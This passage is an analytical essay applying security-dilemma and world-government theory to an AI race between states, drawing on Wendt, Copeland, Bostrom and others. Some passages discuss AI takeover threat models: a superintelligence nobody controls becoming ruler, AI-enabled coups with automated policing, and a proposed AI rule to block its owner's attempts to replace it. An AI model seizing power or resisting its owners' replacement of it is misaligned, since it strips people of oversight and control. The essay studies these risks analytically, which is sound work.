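The holder of a lead can exploit it only until others catch up. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese AI models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours gives a similar estimate of six and a half months. America's atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, about seven times as long as the average gap Epoch AI found.

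With a seven-month lag, the leader would have any particular ability, such as a new way to find mobile missile launchers, to itself for about seven months. The window doesn't necessarily close then, because if the leader keeps improving, the follower stays seven months behind indefinitely. The lag also compares models the public can use. A company may have a better model that it hasn't released, so the real gap could be longer or shorter.

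At the present pace of progress, a seven-month lead is probably too short to give a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney notes that supremacy depends on the size of the gap in ability, so no threshold gives supremacy to whoever reaches it a week before its rivals. Rivals could also prepare decoys during the years it would take to turn better software into new sensors and interceptors.

The estimates would be badly misleading if AI began to speed up its own development. If the leader's research became ten times as fast and the follower reached the same point seven months later, the leader would by then have made 70 months, or nearly six years, of progress at the old pace. The gap in time would still be seven months, but the difference in ability could be enormous. The tenfold acceleration is only an illustration, and shortages of chips or electricity might prevent it. Theft of the leader's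 model would shorten the gap, though a country with far less computing power might not be able to use the model fully.

A short lead can make an attack more or less tempting, depending on whether the follower expects progress to accelerate. If progress stays steady, the follower can wait, since it loses little by being seven months behind. If it expects an acceleration, a short lead makes sabotage more attractive, because a six-month delay would almost close the gap. The same delay would do little against a four-year lead. The danger is therefore likely to be greatest when a close follower becomes convinced that the leader's AI is about to start improving itself. Rendall and colleagues likewise think states would be most willing to risk nuclear war once it was evident that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

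That moment may be hard to recognize. Delaney observes that recursive self-improvement has no sharp beginning, and that the United States could expand its computing capacity and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth fighting over. In the model, small steps keep the peace because B compensates A for each one. Without compensation, small steps would only delay A's alarm, and A might then react to the whole accumulated loss.

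### Lowering the pressure

A leader can make an attack less likely to succeed. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that AI development doesn't depend on a few sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the whole AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

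Mueller warns, however, that hardening may be worth little if it leaves gaps, since the attacker can choose the weak point, and that an attack that takes few resources may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Hardening also takes years. If a rival feels safe only because it could stop the project in an emergency, the construction period creates another window for attack, and the rival has to decide whether to act before the sites are secure.

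Threats of retaliation do more to deter large attacks than small ones. A state couldn't bomb American data centers anonymously, but it might hope to hide a cyberattack. A threat to reply in kind may not help either, because a state that is losing the race might happily accept damage to its own AI program in exchange for equal damage to the leader's.

The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Assurance addresses the cause of the pressure to strike most directly, but a state may break its promises once it becomes more powerful. Delaney suggests that the United States might get around this problem by writing into the rules that govern its AI systems that the systems must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard.

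Such a rule would be an unusual promise, since breaking it would require the help of systems designed to refuse. It might even outlast a change of government. But a foreign rival would need to confirm that the rule was in every powerful system, that it worked, and that nobody was secretly training an exception. Many safety researchers would also be reluctant to build an AI that blocks its owner's attempts to replace it. Without such a rule, a leader can still slow its advance and share each gain as it comes, so that no rival faces a sudden loss that makes war look like the safer choice.

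## How to test the claim that the dilemma is inevitable

A leader in AI that slows its advance and shares the gains may calm its rivals for some years. But if anarchy itself makes states fear one another, the fear will return with the next technology or change of government, and anyone who wants to secure civilization has to plan for permanent suspicion.

Booth and Wheeler describe three attitudes to the security dilemma. Fatalists think states can never escape security competition. Mitigators think treaties, inspections and defensive weapons can ease it, perhaps for a long time, but cannot end it. Transcenders think that people made the present system and can replace it with one in which states do not fear each other. Mearsheimer is close to the fatalists, and most of Jervis's advice fits the mitigators. With AI, a fatalist will want to own the strongest system, a mitigator will want limits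 that others can check, and a transcender will try to build relations in which states do not fear a neighbor's AI.

### Wendt's first encounter

In *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued that anarchy permits power politics but does not cause it. Wendt is a constructivist, meaning he thinks states' interests depend on shared ideas about who they and others are.

He imagines two actors, ego and alter, who meet with no shared history. Both want to survive but not to conquer. Ego makes a gesture, such as laying down its weapons or advancing. Alter interprets it and responds, ego interprets the response, and each begins to form expectations. If each keeps acting in ways that the other finds threatening, they become enemies and a security dilemma develops. If each looks after the other's safety, they may come to treat it as part of their own.

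Wendt imagines a first visit by aliens. People would be alert, but would decide whether to attack based on what the visitors did. They would go to war if a thousand ships arrived and destroyed New York, but would probably give a friendly reply to a single ship with a message of peace.

A friendly message is easy for hostile aliens to send too, though. Suppose people think the aliens are equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, and that peaceful aliens would send such a message 90 percent of the time and hostile ones 60 percent. One message raises the chance that the aliens are peaceful to 60 percent, and five such gestures, if independent, raise it to 88 percent. But if the aliens decide only once whether to behave well throughout, the last four gestures add no evidence. Wendt's process works best when each gesture is a separate decision and is hard for a hostile actor to fake.

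Wendt accepts that a single aggressive state can force its neighbors to arm. The damage depends on when that state appears. States that already treat an attack on one as an attack on all can resist the aggressor together and still trust each other afterwards, while states that distrust each other will struggle to unite. The likely members of a civilizational security project would therefore benefit from building trust before an emergency.

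In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt describes three cultures that can exist under anarchy. Enemies put no limits on their violence toward each other, rivals may fight but accept each other's right to exist, and friends settle disputes without force and defend each other. He observes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

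States may follow a culture's rules because others force them to, because doing so benefits them, or because they think the rules are right. This means states can act as friends without believing in the rules of friendship, and they can also be enemies who think enmity is right. Wendt points out that deeply shared ideas are harder to change, so his theory gives no reason to think ending an old rivalry will be easy.

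### States that stopped preparing for war

Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett collected the main evidence for Wendt's view in *Security Communities* (1998). They took the term from the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who used it in the 1950s for groups of states whose people confidently expect to settle their disputes without war. They argue that states first cooperate for ordinary reasons, such as trade or a common enemy. Through frequent contact and joint organizations, the states then learn what to expect of each other, and they may develop trust and a shared identity.

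The best sign of such a community is that its members' militaries stop planning for war with each other. In the 1920s a Canadian officer drew up a plan to raid the northern United States to delay an American invasion. In 1930 the United States approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with Britain that included invading Canada. Both countries later abandoned these plans and built a joint air defense command. The United States could have conquered Canada throughout this period, so a change in relative power does not explain why the planning stopped.

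Norway and Sweden mobilized troops against each other in 1905, when Norway left their union. They settled the dispute by negotiation, agreed to dismantle border fortifications, and have not fought since. No authority stood above the two countries, so anarchy does not always produce a serious security dilemma.

These cases do not show how often countries can avoid the dilemma, because scholars picked them for being peaceful. Many of the countries were also rich democracies with a common enemy. The expectation of peace does not always last, either. In January 2025 President Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and spoke of using economic pressure to annex Canada.

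### Why states might cling to a rivalry

In *Ontological Security in World Politics* (2006), Jennifer Mitzen argues that states need physical safety and also a stable sense of who they are, which she calls ontological security. People meet this second need through routines, especially in their relations with others, and can become attached even to harmful routines because without them they would not know how to act. Mitzen thinks states do the same, so hostile states may fail to become friends even when neither wants the other's land.

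Mitzen thinks conflict can last because it is so predictable, whereas most theories of the security dilemma blame uncertainty for conflict. Two security seekers may begin arming because each is unsure of the other's motives. After many rounds they still don't know those motives, but each can predict the other's behavior well enough to plan. Competing becomes part of each state's identity, and both may come to prefer the familiar conflict to an unfamiliar peace.

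If Mitzen is right, evidence of peaceful motives may have no effect on a government that has stopped asking about motives. She applies this argument to the Oslo process of the 1990s, in which Israelis and Palestinians tried to build confidence in small steps. She thinks it failed partly because it gave them no new routines in which each could recognize the other as a security seeker.

Mitzen says her cases illustrate the claim but do not test it. It is unclear whether a state has a self that needs protection as a person does, and officials may prolong a conflict for simpler reasons, such as budgets or votes, as she acknowledges. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020) write in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics* that research on the subject "seems to have reached an impasse". The theory does make one useful prediction, that states rigidly attached to a rivalry will stop debating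 each other's motives and stop looking for a way out.

### Copeland's reply

Dale Copeland, who traced major wars to fear of decline, thinks Wendt neglects the main problem, which is states' uncertainty about each other's intentions. In *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000), he argues that this uncertainty remains whatever culture states seem to share. It covers present motives, as *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* also argues, but Copeland puts more weight on uncertainty about the future.

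Copeland's full essay, which Guzzini and Leander (2005) reprinted in *Constructivism and International Relations*, uses parts of Wendt's theory to argue against him. If states can cooperate out of self-interest as well as because they think it right, good behavior does not show which kind of state is cooperating. States also have reasons to deceive, which Wendt does not address. And a sincerely friendly state may change because of events at home that foreign diplomacy can barely influence. Wendt sets domestic politics aside to keep his theory simple, but Copeland thinks domestic politics is what makes prudent leaders worry about losing power.

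The arming game between states A and B shows what each side of the argument gets right. Suppose A's identity adds b to the value of arming, whatever B does. If B is a friend, arming feels like a betrayal and b is negative. If A is attached to the rivalry, b is positive. The trust A needs before it holds back is (2 + b)/3 in the original game. It is (8 + b)/9 in the version where attack is easy and A gets −6 if it alone holds back.

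| A's relation to B | b | Trust required, original game | Trust required, attack easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | −1 | 33% | 78% |
| No history | 0 | 67% | 89% |
| Rival, mild attachment | 0.5 | 83% | 94% |
| Rival, strong attachment | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Friendship halves the trust required in the original game, which supports Wendt. When attack is easy, friendship lowers the requirement by only 11 points, because a friend that turned hostile could do terrible damage. This supports Copeland. The last row shows Mitzen's case, in which no amount of reassurance gives A a reason to hold back.

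Copeland's argument is much stronger against restraint in AI than against most ordinary disarmament. If B has a 1 percent chance each year of turning hostile, A can be only 78 percent sure that B will still be friendly in 25 years, but A can watch B in the meantime and rearm if B changes, so long as it has time. A country can replace a disbanded tank division within a few years, but it may never be able to recover if it lets a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage.

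### Two historical tests

Wendt used the end of the Cold War to show how states might leave a rivalry on purpose. Soviet leaders stopped believing that capitalist and socialist states must be enemies, and Mikhail Gorbachev recognized that Soviet aggression had helped keep the conflict going. He then withdrew troops from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and accepted larger weapons cuts than the West did. Wendt calls this "altercasting", treating others as if they already had the role one wants them to take. He adds that it fails unless the other side responds in kind. Mitzen observes that the United States at first dismissed the Soviet gestures as tricks and accepted them only after others had.

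Wohlforth, a realist, gives more weight to money. He notes that Soviet leaders were already reluctant to use force during the Polish crisis of 1980–81, before Gorbachev took power. By 1989 the country had far fewer resources to spare, so its restraint in Central Europe was not surprising. Wendt also lists the Soviet Union's failure to keep up with the West among the causes. Lack of money explains why Moscow cut back, but it explains less well why Moscow tried so hard to remove the West's reasons for fear.

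Constructivists did not predict the change. Kubálková points out in *The Tale of Two Constructivisms at the Cold War's End* that Wendt wrote about Gorbachev's "new thinking" only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The case is also hard for Copeland to explain, since the Soviet Union was a great power in steep decline and did not start a major war, though nuclear weapons may be the reason. Russia's later attacks on Ukraine fit his warning that a state's intentions can change. A constructivist could answer that Russia and the West never finished becoming friends, but when a theory can explain both friendship and its collapse, neither outcome gives it much support.

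Western Europe offers a somewhat better test, because theorists made opposing forecasts. In *Back to the Future* (1990), Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would become less stable after the Cold War order ended. Wendt suggested that 40 years of cooperation might have changed what the western European states wanted, so they would not return to their old rivalries when the Soviet threat disappeared. More than 30 years later, France and Germany still do not arm against each other, which favors Wendt.

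The result is less decisive than it looks, because American troops stayed. American protection deterred outsiders and also gave France and Germany much less reason to worry about each other, so nobody can say how much of the peace came from a shared identity. Norway and Sweden kept the peace for decades before any American guarantee, but they are small countries.

German rearmament may show which of the two explanations is right. In May 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he wanted Germany to have the strongest conventional army in Europe. If uncertainty about the future is enough to create fear, France and Poland should start preparing against Germany as they lose confidence in American protection. If the shared identity is real, they should mostly welcome a stronger ally.

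### Who speaks for humanity

In the Danish scholar Ole Wæver's account of Europe's peace, Western European states stopped discussing each other as threats and treated their disputes as ordinary politics. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde described the opposite process, which they called securitization. A speaker declares that something valuable faces an existential threat. If the audience accepts this, the speaker gains license for measures that normal rules would forbid, such as secrecy, conscription or force. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, and in both cases other states see the exceptional measures.

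Scholars use the term "macrosecuritization" when the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as humanity. The theory has a gap here, because humanity has no parliament or electorate that could accept or reject the claim that it is under threat. A government that invokes human survival usually addresses its own citizens and allies. If the G7 declared an emergency over AI, its members would represent about a tenth of the world's people.

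The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, claimed that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat, because a state that fights in humanity's name puts its enemy outside humanity. This is too cynical as a general rule, since some dangers do threaten everyone, but it fairly describes how a rival may hear the claim. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a policy made in humanity's name would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Western governments use this language, and *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how China has also appealed to humanity, civilization and nature in debates about the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate. Two governments can each claim to protect humanity and see the other as the obstacle.

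Nathan Sears's *Existential security* (2020) proposes a security policy that protects humankind as a whole. Its means include mutual restraint and resilience, and it still relies on states and global institutions to do the protecting. Sears later developed a theory of "macrosecuritisation failure", as Global Policy's *Two meetings* calls it, which tries to explain why great powers fail to deal with existential risks. He thought the outcome depended on whether the great powers agreed. Each hears one appeal to protect humanity from a dangerous technology and another to protect the nation by mastering the technology first. Without agreement, governments usually follow the appeal to the nation, because one that holds back alone is in the worst position in an assurance game.

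The record mostly supports him. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. States did act together to protect the ozone layer from 1987, but the harmful chemicals gave no country power over another, and industry could develop substitutes. Advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons than like those chemicals.

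Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that the two appeals overlap, because a nation cannot survive the collapse of civilization. He recommends better relations among the great powers and "common security", in which rivals seek safety together. This advice is sensible, but it requires much of the trust that rivals in a security dilemma lack.

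### Whether talk of an AI race creates one

If shared ideas can make states into enemies, calling AI development a race could help start one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned of this and argued that the rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing, by encouraging developers to neglect safety and governments to avoid cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025).

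The missile gap shows how a false story about a rival can enlarge an arms buildup. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force later in the decade. The false story probably made the buildup larger, but it was not the only cause, since Soviet leaders had boasted about their missiles and both countries would have built some anyway.

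American policy on AI already shows signs of securitization. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which proposed exempting some data centers from ordinary environmental review. The administration was using the danger of losing to China to justify relaxing normal rules. People can also use warnings of human extinction to justify other measures, including sabotaging a rival's laboratory.

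American talk cannot have created all of China's ambition. In its 2015 industrial plan, China set out to reduce its reliance on foreign technology, including chips, and in 2017 it announced that it would become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Both plans came years before the American chip controls of October 2022. But a country can want to lead an industry without trying to reach superintelligence first, so the claim that Americans helped create the rivalry is much more plausible for superintelligence than for AI in general.

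It is also hard to separate the effects of what American officials said from the effects of what they did. They talked about a race while restricting chip exports, and the restrictions alone gave China a reason to compete. An assessor could look for periods when one changed and the other didn't. If Washington relaxed its controls but kept talking about victory, and Chinese efforts became less urgent, the controls would seem to have mattered more. If Chinese officials instead kept citing American speeches to justify a crash program, the talk would seem more important.

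### Evidence an assessor should look for

Some possible events would count against each view.

| What happens | Which claim it weakens |
|---|---|
| American protection ends and western European states still do not prepare against each other | Uncertainty about future intentions is enough to make states fear each other |
| They start planning against each other within a few years | A shared identity had replaced their fear |
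| Old rivals answer verified restraint with restraint of their own | States become too attached to rivalry to learn |
| China's AI effort follows its supply of chips and ignores changes in American rhetoric | Talk of a race created the rivalry |

Identities are easiest to judge from behavior that continues when nobody is watching. If a country's planners have no secret war plan against a partner, and its opposition parties also regard the partner as a friend, the relationship is more likely to survive the next election.

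Institutions can reduce the trust required by creating habits that neither side wants to break. Mitzen suggests regular public meetings where states must justify their actions by their shared aims, and she interprets the meetings of Europe's great powers after 1815 as an example. Governments might also jointly investigate AI accidents and publish their findings. Such meetings would not remove Copeland's worry that a state might later change course, so members would also need time to respond if one did.

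Rhetoric is weaker evidence, but changes in it can still be informative. A leader who tells a hostile domestic audience that the rival has legitimate fears takes a political risk. Claiming to speak for humanity while refusing outsiders any say over the project carries no such risk, and outsiders have good reason to discount the claim.

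## How to decide whether a world authority would end the dilemma

Friendship between states can lapse, and a state that relied on it may not have time to rearm. The other way out of the dilemma is to end anarchy by creating an authority over states with the power to protect them and enforce their agreements. People escaped much the same danger by forming governments, so states might be able to do the same.

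In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a ruler live in dread because they are easy to kill, and even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. States also arm against each other, but they are much harder to destroy, and their subjects can still farm and trade behind a defended border. Hobbes therefore saw no pressing need for a sovereign over sovereigns. But his argument depends on states being hard to destroy, and weapons can make them easier to destroy.

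John Herz, who had named the security dilemma, thought nuclear weapons had left the state unable to provide the protection for which people obeyed it. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he described the modern state as a territory surrounded by a hard shell of forts and armies. Such states had replaced feudal lords after cannon made castle walls useless. Bombers and missiles pass over the shell, and with nuclear warheads they can destroy a country without first defeating its army.

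Herz (1968) took back some of this in *The Territorial State Revisited*. By then the superpowers had deterred each other for years, and dozens of former colonies had become territorial states. He was right to reconsider, because a state that cannot stop a missile may still keep its people safe by threatening to retaliate.

### Violence interdependence

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney built a general theory on this idea, most fully in his book *Bounding Power*. Inoguchi (2008) reviewed the book and welcomed it as part of a revival of classical political theory in the study of world politics. Deudney's central concept is violence interdependence, the degree to which actors in different places can seriously harm one another.

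Deudney argues that people who can destroy each other quickly need a common government, so the area that needs one grows with the reach of weapons. An army that marches 25 kilometers a day needs 40 days to cover 1,000 kilometers, which gives the defender time to raise troops. A missile can cover 10,000 kilometers in about half an hour. Wendt (2003) reports in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that Deudney compares states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs. Deudney claims that people now have a strong reason to want a world government, but not that one will appear as a result.

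Deudney does not think a world authority has to be a single hierarchy. A ruler strong enough to stop everyone else from fighting can also attack his own subjects, so Deudney treats hierarchy as a danger as well as anarchy. He calls his alternative negarchy, an arrangement in which members bind one another so that none can attack or rule the rest.

His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The member states kept their own militias, the central army was small, and Congress, the president and the courts could block one another. For most of that period the states did not prepare for war with each other. But two oceans also protected them, and the arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. The case shows that mutual restraint can replace a single hierarchy for decades, but it is weak evidence that such restraint would survive a bitter dispute among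 nuclear powers.

### Whether deterrence is enough

Hobbes's reasoning may not apply to nuclear states as neatly as Herz first thought. Wendt recounts an objection from the philosopher Gregory Kavka that a nuclear attacker, unlike a murderer in a land without police, cannot expect to survive. States may therefore prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

Campbell Craig replies that deterrence would have to work forever. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), he lists ways it could fail, such as a faulty warning system or a leader who panics. He concludes that the only apparent way to rule out nuclear war permanently is a world government strong enough to keep states from having nuclear arsenals.

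His standard is extremely demanding. To have a 90 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 1,000 years, the world would need to keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 9,500. But a world government would have to meet the same standard. People would still know how to build nuclear weapons, and a civil war could lead them to build them.

Kavka's second objection concerns how a world government would start. Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing state, but before a state exists, anyone who disarms first is at the mercy of those who have not, so people may never form a state that would benefit them all. The American theorists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau faced this problem around 1960. They concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but according to Craig they had no idea how to create one that both superpowers would accept.

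### Wendt's five stages

Wendt thinks states would overcome this problem if their identities changed. He argues that people want safety and also recognition, which means being accepted by others as independent subjects with rights, and that groups want recognition too. Anarchy lets them fight for it and pushes them to invent better weapons, which makes fighting increasingly destructive. He expects these pressures to lead to a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence.

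| Stage | How states treat each other | Why Wendt thinks it cannot last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | Conquered peoples revolt, and equal rivals exhaust each other |
| Society of states | As sovereign rivals that may still fight limited wars | Wars become costlier, and citizens resist dying in them |
| World society | As members that settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
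| Collective security | As allies who all defend one another | Any member can withdraw and rearm |
| World state | As equals under enforceable law | He expects it to last |

Wendt calls the last step the hardest to explain, since great powers already have most of what a world state could offer them. He answers that weaker states and groups will acquire more destructive weapons, and that smaller powers may merge to balance the great ones. Staying out of a world state would then become dangerous even for the strongest. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, though he said the theory did not depend on the date.

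Members of his world state could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, as long as some body could make binding decisions about violence and enforce them. He thought a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

Vaughn Shannon objected, in an exchange with Wendt published as *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), that this theory neglects the human agency that constructivists usually stress. It is also hard to see what evidence could count against the theory, because Wendt allows for any number of setbacks and sets no deadline. Even an Axis conquest of the world would have fitted it, because he thinks the conquered would either have revolted or won recognition. It is safer to read him as identifying a pressure toward world government than as showing that it is inevitable.

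### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Wendt and Craig worry mainly about states, but a technology that anyone could use to kill millions would threaten civilization even if every state were peaceful. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

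Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things nearly everyone condemns, and states have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means that at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade.

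He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table gives only a rough idea of the remedy.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reason to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker unharmed | Binding restraint among the powerful |
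| 2b | Many people gain from acts that each do slight harm | Much worse global warming | Rules that every state enforces |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Better research before anyone proceeds |

Type 2a includes the security dilemma at its worst, when each side can survive only by striking first. A world authority that controlled the weapons would remove that motive. It would do little about Type 0, in which a technology has a hidden risk of causing devastation by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A world authority would probably have relied on the same scientists and missed the same error.

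Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require far more preventive policing and global governance. For some Type 1 technologies, governments would need to monitor everyone in real time, perhaps starting before the technology was invented. He imagines people wearing devices with cameras and microphones, and AI helping to review the recordings.

Nick Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his 2018 response, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way the hypothesis describes, and warns about the harms of relying too much on governance.

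### What the many-actor calculation depends on

If 1,000 actors each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 63 percent, even though almost every actor is harmless. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
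| 1,000 independent actors, 1 in 1,000 each | 63% |
| Better defenses cut each actor's chance to 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Controls leave only 50 actors with the means | 4.9% |
| Civilization can absorb two disasters but not three | 8% |
| Ten actors have a 1 in 10 chance each, and the rest have none | 65% |
| There is a 10% chance that the weapon works, and each actor then has a 1 in 100 chance | 10% |

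The assumption that the actors' risks are independent is the easiest to overlook. In the last row, each actor's overall chance of causing catastrophe is still 1 in 1,000, but these chances all depend on the same unknown, whether the weapon works. The total chance of catastrophe falls from 63 to 10 percent. But if the weapon does work, catastrophe is almost certain, so evidence that it works should change policy quickly.

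The row with ten dangerous actors has nearly the same total as the original case but calls for a different response. If the police can identify those ten, they don't need to watch the other 990. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance is strongest when nobody can tell in advance who is dangerous.

The period that the 1 in 1,000 chance covers also matters. If each actor has that chance every year, catastrophe is nearly certain within a decade, but if the chance is spread over a lifetime, a civilization has decades to improve its defenses.

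### Whether danger requires a world government

The world could move from the first row of the table to a safer one without a global authority. Vaccines, clean indoor air and prompt software repairs would lower each attacker's chance of success, and reserves of food and medicine would let civilization absorb more failures. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, though he adds that this may never happen for nuclear weapons. The evidence on biological and cyber attacks is too mixed to tell how soon it could happen for them.

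A narrow authority may also be enough. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that individuals would not need their own machines. Governments could adopt common rules for those companies without giving up control of their armies or taxes. If this left only 50 of the 1,000 actors with the means to cause a catastrophe, the chance of one would be about 5 percent. That chance would rise again if dangerous people moved to a country that refused to join, so a narrow authority still needs nearly every country to join.

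Narrow authority works less well against the great powers. Wendt calls unauthorized violence by "rogue" great powers the key problem for any arrangement short of a world state. Craig points out that the European Union, despite its shared institutions, could not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq. A body that licenses DNA companies would be even less able to restrain a government that thought it could win by striking first.

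Great powers can sometimes restrain each other without a higher authority, through secure arsenals, inspections and limits on particular weapons, so danger alone does not show that a world government is needed. The case for one would be strongest if a single small group could kill billions, no affordable defense existed, and the dangerous people could not be identified beforehand. It would also be strong if a first strike could disarm a rival and nobody could restore the rival's protection. Even then, the authority would have to be less dangerous than what it prevents.

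### Tyranny with no exit

Immanuel Kant considered a world state in the eighteenth century but decided against it, partly because he feared it would become despotic. Craig explains that a despotic world state would be worse than a despotic country because there would be no other states to defeat the tyrant, help rebels or take in refugees.

Craig offers two replies. The first is that war has become far more destructive since Kant's time, so the alternative to world government is now worse. The second, taken from Deudney, is that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it could not use outside threats to justify heavy taxes, conscription and censorship, as rulers often do.

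The second reply is much weaker if Bostrom is right about Type 1 vulnerabilities. An authority created to stop unknown individuals from destroying civilization would have a permanent enemy at home. It could use that enemy to justify searches and secret arrests as easily as governments now use foreign armies.

Suppose, with invented figures, that anarchy carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A world authority would cut this to 0.1 percent but add a 0.3 percent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. Ord counts such tyranny as an existential catastrophe too. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe or tyranny is 39 percent under anarchy and 33 percent under the authority, so the authority is somewhat safer.

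The comparison reverses if new defenses will end the original danger after 30 years. The chance of disaster over the century is then 14 percent under anarchy and 28 percent under a permanent authority, because the risk of tyranny continues. If the authority dissolved as soon as the danger passed, the chance would fall to 11 percent. A temporary authority would therefore be much safer than a permanent one, but its rulers would have good reason to insist that the danger remained.

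AI could also create a world authority that few people had agreed to. *AGI and World Government*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how this might happen. The first project to build AGI has to decide whom the system will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AI quickly improved to superintelligence, that board could become more powerful than any state. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence nobody controlled might become the ruler itself.

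In reply to Kant, Wendt argues that a despotic world state would be unstable because people denied equal recognition would keep struggling for it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives a reason to doubt that they would succeed. A small group with sole access to advanced AI could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might expose the plot. If machines also did the policing, repression might take so little effort that it could last a very long time.

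Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, accepts concentrated power and tries to make the ruler safe. He argues that technology is spreading the power to attack so widely that the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton", a world authority run by a friendly superintelligence. The proposal removes corrupt human rulers, but if the designers were wrong about whether the system was friendly, nobody would be left to correct them. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, raises a problem that remains even if the system is friendly. Theories of government have assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Rost argues that if the gap between their minds is permanent and very large, citizens can't check the ruler's reasons and remain subject to its will.

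*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* is more hopeful. In its model, people who can flee to a rival AI are harder to exploit, and even a monopolist would have reason not to ruin people whose output it could share. This gives the monopolist a reason to limit plunder, but not necessarily to leave people free, since they can be productive without freedom. The reason to limit plunder would also weaken if AI could produce nearly everything without human help.

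Deudney and Devanshu Singh extend Deudney's approach to this problem in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), an essay on controlling superintelligence and on republican constitutionalism, the tradition of dividing power so that no one can abuse it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* makes a similar case about AGI, starting with the Greek historian Polybius, who attributed Rome's stability to consuls, senate and assemblies that could check one another.

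Suppose five bodies share control of a world authority's AI, and each has a 10 percent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant. If any three can command the system, the tyrant has about a 0.9 percent chance of gaining control. Requiring all five to agree lowers this to 1 in 100,000. But if each body also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing to act in an emergency, unanimity would block action 41 percent of the time, while the three-of-five rule would block it less than 1 percent of the time. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently. If all five took advice from the same AI, a single fault in it could mislead them all.

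### Where the dilemma goes

A world authority that could reliably stop attacks would end the security dilemma among states, because they would no longer have to arm against each other, but it could reappear among the groups that compete to run the authority. Wendt notices a small version of this problem in Hobbes. The soldiers and police who make up the common power are armed, so each is a potential threat to the others, and no higher power protects them from one another.

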